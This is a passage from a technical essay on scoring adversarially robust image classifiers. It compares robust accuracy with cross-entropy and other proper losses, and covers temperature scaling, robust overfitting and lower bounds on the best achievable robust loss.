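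An attacker facing a two-class scanner doesn't need to know any owner's threshold to find the worst perturbation. At every threshold, the owner's loss stays the same or rises as $p_y$ falls, so the perturbation that makes $p_y$ as small as the budget allows maximizes every owner's loss and any weighted total of those losses. It also maximizes label error, the Brier score and cross-entropy.

The worst case of a total can be smaller than the total of the separate worst cases, because each may require a different perturbation. With two classes, one perturbation achieves all of them, so the two quantities are equal. Robust cross-entropy is then exactly the weighted total of the robust losses at every threshold, and robust error is twice the robust loss at $c = 1/2$.

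With three classes this can fail. In the earlier example, the first class is true, and one attack leads to probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and another to (0.48, 0.50, 0.02). Suppose one user acts on the predicted label, and a second user sends the image to a human whenever the first class has a probability below 0.45. The first attack harms only the second user, by triggering a needless review, while the second attack harms only the first user, by producing a wrong label. If the budget allows only these two changes, no single perturbation is worst for both users.

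The worst perturbation under cross-entropy can also differ from the worst under the Brier score. If the first class is the true label, an output of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a higher cross-entropy than (0.42, 0.58, 0), 0.916 against 0.868, but a lower Brier score, 0.54 against 0.67.

The threshold formula doesn't extend beyond two classes either. With two classes, a single threshold from 0 to 1 defines each basic decision problem. Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) proved in *Composite Multiclass Losses* that no equally simple family of basic losses exists for three or more classes. Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is still sensitive to damage that label error doesn't measure, but it can't be interpreted as a total over such thresholds.

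### The objection from honest doubt

The main objection to these losses concerns ambiguous images. Suppose 70% of careful viewers would label a blurred photograph "horse" and 30% would label it "deer", and the test set records one viewer's answer. A classifier can do no better than to give "horse" a probability of 0.70. But if the recorded label is "horse", that classifier's cross-entropy is 0.357, while an overconfident classifier that gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of only 0.010. The one-hot target assigns the recorded label a probability of 1, so the loss seems to penalise justified doubt.

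On that one image, it does. But three times in ten the recorded label would be "deer", and then the bluff is very expensive. These are the expected losses over both possible labels:

| Probability given to "horse" | Label error | Linear loss | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.588 | 1.389 |

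The Brier score and cross-entropy are strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities always give a lower expected loss than any other answer. Label error is proper but not strictly proper, because every answer that puts "horse" first has the same expected loss as the true probabilities, and no answer has a lower one. The linear loss isn't proper. Its expected value keeps falling until the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 1, so it rewards overconfidence, as Gneiting and Raftery note of its counterpart for continuous quantities.

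A loss can be strictly convex in $p_y$ without being proper. The squared loss $(1-p_y)^2$ is strictly convex in $p_y$, and with two classes it is strictly proper. But with three classes and true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the prediction that minimizes its expected value is about (0.61, 0.35, 0.03), which exaggerates the leading class. The full Brier score avoids this by also scoring the probabilities of the other classes. Cross-entropy avoids it using only $p_y$, and Waghmare and Ziegel prove that the logarithm is essentially the only differentiable function of the true outcome's probability that does. This is a good reason to accept that cross-entropy ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

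For a strictly proper loss, the expected loss splits into two parts. Write $\eta$ for the true probabilities. For cross-entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \eta}[-\log p_y] = \underbrace{-\sum_k \eta_k \log \eta_k}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \eta_k \log \frac{\eta_k}{p_k}}_{\text{excess}}$$

The first part is the entropy of the label, which no classifier can reduce. The second part, the excess loss, is zero only when $p = \eta$. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and an overconfident prediction of 0.99 adds an excess loss of 0.778. For the Brier score, the irreducible part is $1 - \sum_k \eta_k^2$ and the excess is the squared distance between $p$ and $\eta$.

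So the loss includes an irreducible penalty for justified doubt, but this penalty is the same for every classifier and can't affect a ranking on the same images. It does affect comparisons between test sets. A robust cross-entropy of 0.9 on ambiguous photographs may be a better result than 0.7 on clear ones. Subtracting the penalty requires an estimate of $\eta$, which would usually take several labels per image.

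Waghmare and Ziegel describe another way to split the expected loss, into miscalibration, the ability to tell cases apart, and the overall uncertainty of the labels. Rescaling the logits can reduce miscalibration, so some of the excess loss may be easy to remove, and rescaling may be all that a network with a poor loss needs.

An attack complicates the argument, because the attacker sees the recorded label before choosing the perturbation. Suppose the classifier gives the blurred image the honest 0.70, but the attacker can move this anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. If the label is "horse", the attacker picks 0.60, and if it is "deer", 0.80. The expected robust cross-entropy is

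$$0.7 \times (-\log 0.60) + 0.3 \times (-\log 0.20) \approx 0.840$$

compared with 0.611 for a classifier that stays at 0.70 throughout the budget. No classifier can do better than 0.611. The attacker could always ignore the label and use one fixed perturbation, and even then the expected loss would be at least the entropy, with equality only for the honest answer. The best strategy on such an image is therefore to be honest at every point the attacker can reach.

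This reply assumes that the attacker can't move an image with a different label to the same points. If the attacker can move two images with different labels to the same point, the classifier has to divide its probability between the labels there, and the best division depends on the loss.

### When a perturbation should lower confidence

The reply also depends on the perturbation leaving $\eta$ unchanged. If a perturbed photograph of a horse still plainly shows a horse, any fall in $p_y$ is a fault. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer fit their original label. Others presumably become ambiguous.

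Suppose an attack turns a clear image of a horse into one that 55% of viewers would call a horse and 45% a deer. A classifier that matches the viewers gives "horse" 0.55 and has a cross-entropy of 0.598 against the original label. One that stays at 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.010. Both predict the original label, but the loss favours the second, which is the worse classifier. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator keeps the original label instead of asking new viewers about the altered image. Label scoring has the same weakness, but only once the image has changed so much that more viewers would choose another class than the original one. A confidence-sensitive loss is affected by every smaller change as well, so it needs a tighter perturbation budget.

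Lower confidence may also be desirable on images that are still recognisable. Wu and colleagues assume that natural images of each class lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs, and that the surfaces for different classes are separate. An ideal classifier would then be confident only near these surfaces, and an attacked image may lie far from them. A system could treat low confidence as a sign of tampering and refuse to answer. On this view, cross-entropy penalises a useful warning when the predicted label is still right.

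A classifier that makes errors under attack can reduce its average loss by being less confident, even if every image remains clear. Suppose a two-class network labels 74% of attacked images correctly but cannot distinguish these from the ones it gets wrong. If it assigns its chosen label a probability of 0.99 every time, its average cross-entropy on those attacked images is about 1.20. If it assigns 0.74 every time, the average is about 0.57. The loss therefore favours lower confidence where errors are common, although a network that assigned 0.99 to the correct label every time would have a far lower average loss of about 0.01.

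The warning works only if confidence falls more on images the network gets wrong than on those it gets right. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. The test used attacks designed to produce confident errors. Confidence separated right labels from wrong ones well for small attack budgets, but much less well as the budget approached 0.03, roughly the standard 8/255.

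## When the two scores rank classifiers differently

In a two-class example, an attacker applies the worst perturbation the budget allows to each of ten images. Under attack, classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on all ten images, while classifier B gives it 0.95 on nine and 0.20 on the tenth. With two classes, the same perturbation is worst for both scores, so these probabilities determine both.

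| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Mean cross-entropy | Mean cross-entropy, all logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.673 | 0.018 |
| B | 90% | 0.207 | 13.9 |

A's loss is $-\log 0.51 \approx 0.673$ on every image. B's loss is 0.051 on nine images and 1.609 on one, which averages 0.207. Robust accuracy ranks A first, while cross-entropy ranks B first. The first ranking suits someone who acts only on the label, because A labels every image correctly. The second suits someone who needs a probability above 0.75 before acting, because they can act correctly on nine of the ten images with B and on none with A.

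Multiplying every logit of both classifiers by 100 changes no labels, so robust accuracy stays at 100% for A and 90% for B. A's probability for the true class rises from 0.51 to 0.982, and its loss falls to 0.018. B now gives its predicted label a probability close to 1 on all ten images, including the one it gets wrong. The loss on that image is about 139, which raises B's average to 13.9, so cross-entropy ranks A first.

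Robust loss therefore depends on both a classifier's decision boundaries and the size of its logits, while robust accuracy depends only on the boundaries.

### Fitting a temperature before comparing

Temperature scaling rescales the logits after training by dividing every logit by one positive number, $T$. Multiplying the logits by 100 is the same as setting $T$ to 0.01. Guo and colleagues chose the $T$ that minimised cross-entropy on held-out images. Because fitting $T$ takes little compute, there is a good case for giving each classifier its own best temperature before comparing robust losses. Otherwise the ranking may mostly reflect which classifier's logits happened to have a size that gives a low loss.

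On the ten images above, B's best temperature is about 0.95, which lowers its loss only from 0.207 to 0.206. A labels every image correctly, so its loss keeps falling towards 0 as $T$ shrinks, and it has no best temperature. With fitted temperatures, A is better on cross-entropy as well as robust accuracy.

When both classifiers make errors, the scores may still disagree after fitting. Suppose C gives the true class a probability of 0.60 on nine attacked images and 0.10 on the tenth, while D gives it 0.95 on eight and 0.45 on the other two.

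| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Mean cross-entropy | At its own best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 0.690 | 0.676 |
| D | 80% | 0.201 | 0.180 |

D makes twice as many errors as C but has a much lower loss after fitting. Temperature scales every margin equally, so it can't change their ratios. The margin on C's error is more than five times the size of those on its correct answers, whereas the margins on D's errors are about one-fifteenth the size of those on its correct answers. Any $T$ that makes C's correct answers confident therefore also gives its error a very large loss.

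The test images are a poor choice for fitting the temperature. A temperature close to 0 looks perfect for A on those ten images, but the first error on a new image would produce a very large loss. The evaluator can instead fit the temperature on held-out images, either clean or attacked.

The earlier two-class network labels 74% of attacked images correctly and has the same confidence on every image. If it labels 94% of clean images correctly, fitting its confidence on clean images gives 0.94, and fitting it on attacked images gives 0.74.

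| Images used to fit $T$ | Confidence | Cross-entropy on clean images | Cross-entropy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.94 | 0.227 | 0.777 |
| Attacked | 0.74 | 0.364 | 0.573 |

Fitting the temperature on clean images suits a system that is rarely attacked, and the resulting robust loss is the loss it would incur under attack. Fitting it on attacked images comes closer to testing the boundaries and relative margins, because it removes as much of the scaling problem as a single temperature can. However, it also ties the temperature to a particular attack budget, which a real attacker may ignore. The difference between the two fits is probably not small for robust networks. Croce and colleagues found most of them underconfident on ordinary images, so fitting on clean images would usually enlarge their logits and increase the loss from their errors under attack.

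With three or more classes, the evaluator also has to repeat the attack at each temperature. In the earlier three-class example, the first perturbation led to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and kept the label right, while the second led to (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) and changed it. The first had the higher cross-entropy. If the owner triples the logits, the true class's probability becomes 0.52 under the first and 0.47 under the second, so the second now has the higher loss, 0.756 against 0.649. An evaluator who reused the old attack would understate the robust loss.

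### Which losses always keep the order

Choosing a different confidence-sensitive loss doesn't solve the problem. Le and colleagues (first posted October 2025, revised 2026) worked out which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as robust error. Their results hold under the usual rule, which lets the attacker move every image by at most $\epsilon$. They also hold under shared budgets, which limit only an average of the distances moved, so the attacker can move some images far and leave others alone.

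A loss ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as robust error, on every finite data set and at every budget, only if it has the form

$$\ell(y, s) = b_y + a\,\ell_{01}(y, s), \qquad a > 0$$

Here $\ell_{01}$ is the zero-one loss, and $b_y$ is a constant that may depend on the true label. Such a loss ranks classifiers in the same order as $\ell_{01}$. The attacker can't change the true labels, so the $b_y$ terms add the same amount to every classifier's average, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the ranking.

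The converse takes more work, but most of it is the A and B example in general form. Suppose a loss keeps the order. On a data set with a single image, a wrong output must then cost more than a right one. Now suppose that two right outputs have different losses, as 0.95 and 0.51 do under cross-entropy. Let one classifier give the cheaper right output on most images and a wrong output on a small share $\lambda$ of them, and let the other give the more expensive right output everywhere. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the classifier that makes errors has the lower average loss, which contradicts the assumption. With the losses of A and B, "small enough" means

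$$\lambda < \frac{0.673 - 0.051}{1.609 - 0.051} \approx 0.399$$

so B could be wrong on three of the ten images and still have a lower loss than A. The assumption therefore forces all right outputs for a given label to have the same loss.

A similar argument applies to wrong outputs. If some errors add less to the loss than others, a classifier that gets slightly more than half its predictions wrong, all with low-loss errors, can have a lower loss than one that makes slightly fewer errors, all of them high-loss. So all errors on a given label must add the same amount to the loss. Repeating the argument with two labels shows that this amount, $a$, must be the same for every true label.

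To extend the argument to include an attacker, Le and colleagues place the images far apart and surround each with a region where the classifier's output is constant. An attacker who must stay within $\epsilon$ of each image can't leave that image's region, so every worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss and the same contradictions follow. If the budget is shared across images, the attacker can push a small share of the data out of its region, but that share approaches zero as the images move further apart. Real images can't be arbitrarily far apart because pixel values have a limited range, so for them they make the budget smaller instead.

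Any loss that penalizes lower confidence in a correct label will rank some classifiers differently from robust error. The Brier score and the linear loss both vary among correct outputs, so neither always preserves the order. The linear loss isn't strictly convex, so strict convexity isn't the cause. Scaling isn't the whole cause either, because the difference of logits ratio, a loss that Croce and Hein use in AutoAttack, has the same problem. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves it unchanged. It still varies among correct outputs, and the theorem excludes it too.

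### How large a reversal can be

Le and colleagues also proved that the two scores can disagree almost completely. For cross-entropy and margin-based losses, and at any budget, they construct data and two classifiers where the one with a robust error as close to 100% as desired has a lower worst-case loss than the one with no robust errors.

The construction works whenever the lowest loss among wrong outputs is greater than the lowest loss among right outputs and no greater than the highest loss among right outputs. (Here, "lowest" and "highest" include values that outputs can approach without reaching.) Under cross-entropy, the loss ranges from nearly 0 to nearly $\log K$ for right outputs and starts at about $\log 2$ for wrong ones, so the condition holds for any number of classes.

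A two-class case with numbers shows how it works. Take two images with the same label, far enough apart that the attacker can't move both to the same point. Let the first carry 99% of the weight in the average. A constant classifier gives the true class 0.501 everywhere, so its robust error is 0 and its robust cross-entropy is 0.691. A spiked classifier gives the true class 0.999 everywhere except at one point within reach of the first image, where it gives 0.499. The attacker moves the first image to that point and can't do any such harm to the second. The spiked classifier's robust error is 99%, and its robust cross-entropy is

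$$0.99 \times (-\log 0.499) + 0.01 \times (-\log 0.999) \approx 0.688$$

which is slightly lower than 0.691.

With ten classes, a classifier that gives the true class probability 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51 on every input is always wrong, with a loss of 0.713. One that gives the true class 0.11 on every input and divides the rest equally among the other nine is always right, but has a higher loss of 2.207.

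Reversals this large can happen only between classifiers with high losses. Every forced error has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so a classifier with a robust error of 99% has a robust cross-entropy of at least 0.686, and the classifier it beats on cross-entropy must have a higher loss.

### From all classifiers to trained ones

The first theorem concerns whether the two scores agree on "every pair of classifiers on every finite data set." Cross-entropy fails this condition, which means the scores disagree about at least one pair of classifiers on at least one data set. This doesn't show that they disagree about any given pair of trained networks on CIFAR-10, or how often they do. The proofs allow any measurable function as a classifier, including one that is wrong at a single isolated point. Ordinary networks are continuous, so they can't have an error at a single point surrounded by confident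 correct answers, though they could have one in a very small region.

What the theorem does rule out is a general licence to substitute one score for the other. Someone who ranks networks by robust cross-entropy and wants conclusions about robust accuracy needs evidence about those networks. (Whether driving a loss all the way to its minimum also minimises robust error is a separate question, called consistency.)

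Le and colleagues looked for disagreements between the two scores among pretrained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They compared a small network, a ResNet-18, with eight others on the test images, using a budget of 8/255 in the max norm. For each network, they searched for harmful perturbations, then used the same set of results to compute the highest label error and, separately, the highest cross-entropy. Under the usual per-image limit and two kinds of shared budget, one of the eight networks, which they call model 4, had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18.

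That is a real disagreement between trained networks, but it was measured on perturbations from a search designed to find label errors. For each correctly classified image, the search looks for the nearest wrong label and keeps the original image and a point just across the boundary, rather than looking for the point where cross-entropy is highest. Under the per-image limit, an image with no wrong label found within the budget contributes its clean loss, even if an attacker could have made the network much less sure. The cross-entropies are therefore lower bounds on the worst case, possibly loose ones, and a search aimed at cross-entropy could change the order of the networks.

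They also built the extreme case from real photographs. For each of the eight pairs, they picked one unaltered CIFAR-10 image that one network mislabels. The other network labels it correctly, both unperturbed and at every perturbed point its search returned. They also required that the network with the wrong label have the lower cross-entropy, and that none of the perturbed points raise either network's loss. On a data set containing only that image, the network with the lower loss has an error of 100% and the other has an error of 0%.

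Such an image can exist only if there are three or more classes and the network that classified it correctly gave the true class a probability below 1/2. The eight images show that trained networks produce these outputs on ordinary photographs. Le and colleagues selected the images for this purpose, so the images don't show how common such cases are.

### Robust overfitting

A related disagreement appears during training. In adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust, the trainer attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy on the attacked versions. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point the robust loss on the training images keeps falling while the robust error on test images rises, which they named robust overfitting.

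In their main CIFAR-10 run, the trainer passed over the training images 200 times and cut the size of the training steps after the 100th and 150th passes. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. They found the same pattern on other data sets. (SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.)

| Data set | Max-norm budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Clean error at the lowest point | Final clean error |
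|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller data sets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published network and fluctuated heavily towards the end.

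In these curves, cross-entropy improves while label error gets worse, but the two are measured on different images. On the test images, both scores get worse together. The 2021 paper *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports that robust test loss and robust test error both begin to rise shortly after the first cut in step size. Most of the rise in loss comes from extremely high losses on images the network already gets wrong, although the loss also rises on images it gets right.

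Larger logits could explain part of the rise in test loss, just as multiplying B's logits by 100 raised its loss from 0.207 to 13.9. But rescaling logits doesn't change the predicted labels, so the extra 8.2 percentage points of robust error on CIFAR-10 must come from decision boundaries that moved to worse places.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best point in its training. Much of the apparent progress of published methods had also come from when researchers stopped training. TRADES, a newer training method that balances clean and robust error, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, which looked like a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. With the same network design and attack, plain adversarial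 training reached 42.3% when Rice and colleagues kept its best version, although they picked that version using the test images, which makes its error look slightly lower than it should.

Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, each used alone, did no better than early stopping. Wider networks had lower robust error, but the gap between their best and final versions remained. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by another classifier helped most clearly, lowering robust error to 40.2%.

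Later work found that more data greatly reduces this overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that with 20 million generated CIFAR-10 images, the best network came at the end of training, so stopping early gained little. Without generated images, the best network came after fewer than 90 of 400 passes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports much milder overfitting with a budget of 2/255 than with the standard 8/255.

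The cause is less settled. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the problem to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels. This fits with how cross-entropy, unlike the zero-one loss, still rewards a higher true-class probability after an image's label has become safe from attack. An experiment in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) is broadly consistent with this explanation. Leaving out training data with a small loss eliminated robust overfitting, while leaving out data with a large loss did not. The paper proposes that attacks on some training images become too weak as the network improves, and that training on these weak examples causes the overfitting. Discarding them is an unattractive fix because it shrinks the training set.

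Researchers were still working on robust overfitting in 2026. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists newer explanations based on training dynamics and on how complex a function robust classification requires. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and averaging the network's weights only partly remedy it. Robey and colleagues instead suspect that the use of a surrogate loss is the cause.

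## The best possible classifier under each score

The robust error of a trained network depends on its design, training data and training procedure, so comparing trained networks can't isolate the effect of the loss. That effect is easier to see with an unrestricted classifier, which can be any function from inputs to probabilities, including functions that no network could learn. The lowest robust loss it can reach on a data set is a lower bound for every real classifier on the same data.

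### Two inputs that can reach the same point

Suppose a data set contains two pictures, a horse with 70% of the weight in the average and a deer with 30%. Each picture is clear, but they are less than twice the attacker's budget apart, so the attacker can turn either into the same intermediate picture. Let $q$ be the probability the classifier gives to "horse" on that picture. The attacker can then lower the probability of the correct class to $q$ for the horse and $1-q$ for the deer. The classifier can prevent the attacker from lowering them further by giving the same answer at every point the attacker can reach, so finding the best classifier only requires choosing $q$.

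| Score | Best $q$ | Lowest worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | anything above 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Linear loss | 1 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.611 |

A classifier can give the intermediate picture only one label, so it must get the deer or the horse wrong. Getting the deer wrong adds 0.3 to the robust error and getting the horse wrong adds 0.7, so the lowest possible robust error is 0.3.

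The robust cross-entropy is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, the same as the expected cross-entropy for the blurred photograph that 70% of viewers called a horse. It is therefore again minimized at $q = 0.7$, as is the Brier score. Here, though, the two original pictures are unambiguous, and the attacker creates the ambiguity by bringing the classes together.

A classifier with $q = 0.7$ minimizes both robust error and robust cross-entropy. With $q = 0.999$, the robust error is still at its minimum of 0.3, but the robust cross-entropy rises to 2.07 because the attacker can now make the classifier nearly certain of a wrong label for the deer.

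Some outputs can also vary without changing the worst-case loss. If the attacker can't turn the deer into the horse's original picture, the classifier can give "horse" 0.99 on that picture and 0.7 on the intermediate one, and its robust cross-entropy will still be 0.611. Two classifiers can therefore both be optimal under attack but have different clean losses.

### One number for each input

Real data sets have many inputs and many overlaps, but the same reasoning applies. García Trillos and García Trillos replaced the search over all functions with a search over one number per input. Call it $\psi_i$, the true-class probability that the classifier guarantees for input $i$ under every allowed perturbation. If input $i$ has weight $w_i$, the lowest robust cross-entropy is the solution of

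$$\min_{\psi} \; -\sum_i w_i \log \psi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in A} \psi_i \le 1$$

for every set $A$ of inputs from different classes that the attacker can move to a common point.

Every classifier satisfies the constraint, because its probabilities at the common point sum to one and each $\psi_i$ is at most the probability assigned to its class there. Conversely, some classifier achieves any values that satisfy the constraint. At each point, the classifier can assign each class the largest $\psi_i$ among that class's inputs that can reach the point. These inputs come from different classes and can all reach the same point, so the constraint ensures that the assigned probabilities sum to at most one. Any class can receive the remainder.

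This turns a problem over infinitely many functions and perturbations into one with as many unknowns as there are inputs. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers can handle it. For the horse and the deer, the only constraint is $\psi_1 + \psi_2 \le 1$.

García Trillos and García Trillos also derived the problem from the attacker's side. The attacker moves the weight of each class within the budget, and the classifier then responds. Under the linear loss, the attacker looks for the smallest amount of weight that covers every class's moved weight at every point. If the horse and the deer both move to the intermediate picture, a weight of 0.7 there covers both, and the risk is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Cross-entropy replaces strict covering with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The same move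 then gives a risk of 0.611. The two sides of the problem have the same value, so an attacker who must commit to a distribution of perturbed inputs first does as well as one who sees the classifier first.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) had already derived the cross-entropy bound for two classes, so the 2025 paper isn't quite right to describe earlier work of this kind as limited to the 0-1 loss. The 2021 paper uses a graph that joins any two inputs of different classes that the attacker can bring together, and requires the guaranteed probabilities of each joined pair to sum to at most one. In the solution, the inputs fall into groups, and each input's guaranteed probability is its class's share of the weight in its group, as with 0.7 and 0.3. The 2025 paper extends this to any number of classes and to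 other convex losses.

With three or more classes, the bound for the linear loss can be lower than any robust error that a classifier could achieve. Take three inputs from different classes, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose sides are 1.9 budgets long. In the Euclidean norm, the attacker can bring any two of them together but not all three. Each of the three meeting points can have only one label. An input is safe only if its class wins at both of its meeting points, so at most one input is safe and the lowest robust error is 0.60. The linear loss does better by giving each class one half at each of its meeting points, for a risk of 0.50. The "0-1" bound of García Trillos and García Trillos is this linear one, so it remains valid for robust error but can be too optimistic. (In the max norm, three inputs that can meet in pairs can always meet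 at one point, so this arrangement needs more inputs.)

### Between the linear loss and cross-entropy

The linear loss and cross-entropy are the ends of a family that García Trillos and García Trillos call $\alpha$-logarithmic losses:

$$\ell_\alpha = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is $1 - p_y$, the linear loss. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches $-\log p_y$. (The family continues beyond 1, with even steeper penalties for low probabilities.) These are the best classifiers for the horse and the deer:

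| $\alpha$ | Probability of "horse" | Probability of "deer" | Lowest risk | Loss if the true class gets zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.392 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 0.477 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 0.546 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.611 | infinite |

The last column shows why small values of $\alpha$ allow zero probabilities. The loss for giving the true class a probability of zero is $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is finite for every $\alpha$ below 1. Under cross-entropy this loss is infinite, so the best classifier can't give zero probability to the true class of any input with positive weight.

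When the loss at zero probability is finite, the best classifier may give a class zero probability, but it doesn't always do so. In this example the odds of horse against deer are $(7/3)^{1/\alpha}$, so the deer's probability shrinks quickly as $\alpha$ falls but reaches zero only at $\alpha = 0$. For any larger $\alpha$, the loss is infinitely steep at zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability to deer always lowers the expected loss. Within the family, only $\alpha = 1$ gives the true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and smaller values give horse more than 0.7.

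For any given prediction, the loss increases with $\alpha$, so the lowest risk at a small $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the risk at every larger $\alpha$, including cross-entropy. The linear loss gives a lower bound of 0.300 on any classifier's robust cross-entropy here, well below the actual limit of 0.611. An intermediate $\alpha$ of 0.75 gives a lower bound of 0.546.

### Lower bounds on small data sets

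García Trillos and García Trillos first tried the method on points in a plane, with 20 points for each of three classes drawn from round Gaussian clouds centred at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). They measured perturbations in the Euclidean norm and solved the problem for several values of $\alpha$ and a range of budgets. The lowest risk rose with the budget and with $\alpha$. At large budgets, where the attacker can mix all three classes, it levelled off at the loss of a uniform guess, which is 0.667 for the linear loss and 1.099 for cross-entropy.

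They then compared the best classifiers for the linear loss and cross-entropy at a budget of 1. The classifiers' probabilities differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes. That fits the two-picture example, since the choice of loss matters only where the attacker can bring classes together.

The second experiment used 50 images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The bounds, computed for $\alpha$ of 0, 0.75 and 1 in both the Euclidean norm and the max norm, again rose with the budget and with $\alpha$. In the max norm they rose in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values, so many pairs come within reach at once.

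To save computing time, they limited the constraints to sets of at most two or three classes. Dropping constraints can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The limit made little difference at small budgets, where few classes overlap, but it must loosen the bound at large ones. If the attacker can make examples of all four digits identical, the true minimum for cross-entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.386$. Constraints on pairs alone allow a guaranteed probability of one half for the correct class on every input, so the bound can't exceed 0.693. With sets of three, it can't exceed 1.099.

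The solver also had trouble with cross-entropy. In the max norm at large budgets, it didn't converge within the step limit, so the experiment gives no cross-entropy bound there. The solution for $\alpha = 0.75$ can be used instead and gives a tighter bound than the linear one. García Trillos and García Trillos found that starting the solver close to the solution for a smaller $\alpha$ sped it up considerably. The data set had only 200 images, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how robust a digit classifier could be.

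Bhagoji and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using 5,000 training images from each of two classes and a specialised algorithm up to 3,000 times faster than a general solver. The lowest possible robust cross-entropy stayed at zero until the Euclidean budget reached about 3.0 for MNIST and about 4.0 for CIFAR-10. The standard max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean perturbation of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1. That is too small for an attacker to make any of the CIFAR-10 training images from different classes coincide, so a perfect score on them is possible in principle. The errors of current robust networks on such data therefore have a cause other than overlap between the classes.

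But a perfect score on a sample doesn't imply a perfect score on new images. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the bound rose as they added images, because more images give the attacker more pairs to bring together. With artificial Gaussian data, for which they could calculate the exact limit, the bound from a sample fell further below that limit as the number of dimensions grew. In high dimensions, samples from two overlapping classes can lie far apart because the space is so large.

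They also compared the bounds with trained networks. These are the robust cross-entropies on the training images for two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

| | Budget 4.6 | Budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with one-hot labels | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |

The soft labels were the probabilities from the optimal solution, with a minimum set for the probability of the correct class. Losses on test images were within 0.005 of those on training images. Training with one-hot labels came fairly close to the limit, and training with soft labels closed about half of the remaining gap at the smaller budget. The true gaps may be larger, because Bhagoji and colleagues measured the networks' loss with AutoAttack, which can miss the perturbation with the highest loss.

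The gap was much larger for robust error than for cross-entropy. Training on the wrong loss could be part of the explanation. But the networks also fell short on the loss they were trained on, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a nearly optimal loss can come with the worst labels

Minimising cross-entropy to get good robust accuracy makes sense if cross-entropy is consistent under attack. A loss is consistent under attack if any sequence of classifiers that drives the robust loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. Most research on this question concerns two classes. If $m$ is the margin in logits and $\phi(m)$ is the loss, cross-entropy is $\phi(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. This is convex in the margin, which is what "convex" means in most of this research. Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2006 that, without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly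 when it has a negative slope at $m = 0$, a condition that cross-entropy meets.

This fails when there is an attacker. Suppose the horse and the deer have equal weight, and the attacker can move each to either of two intermediate pictures. A classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.51 on the first picture and 0.49 on the second. The attacker moves the horse to the second picture and the deer to the first, so the classifier labels both incorrectly.

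| Probabilities of "horse" at the two pictures | Robust cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.713 | 100% |
| 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.695 | 100% |
| 0.5001 and 0.4999 | 0.693 | 100% |

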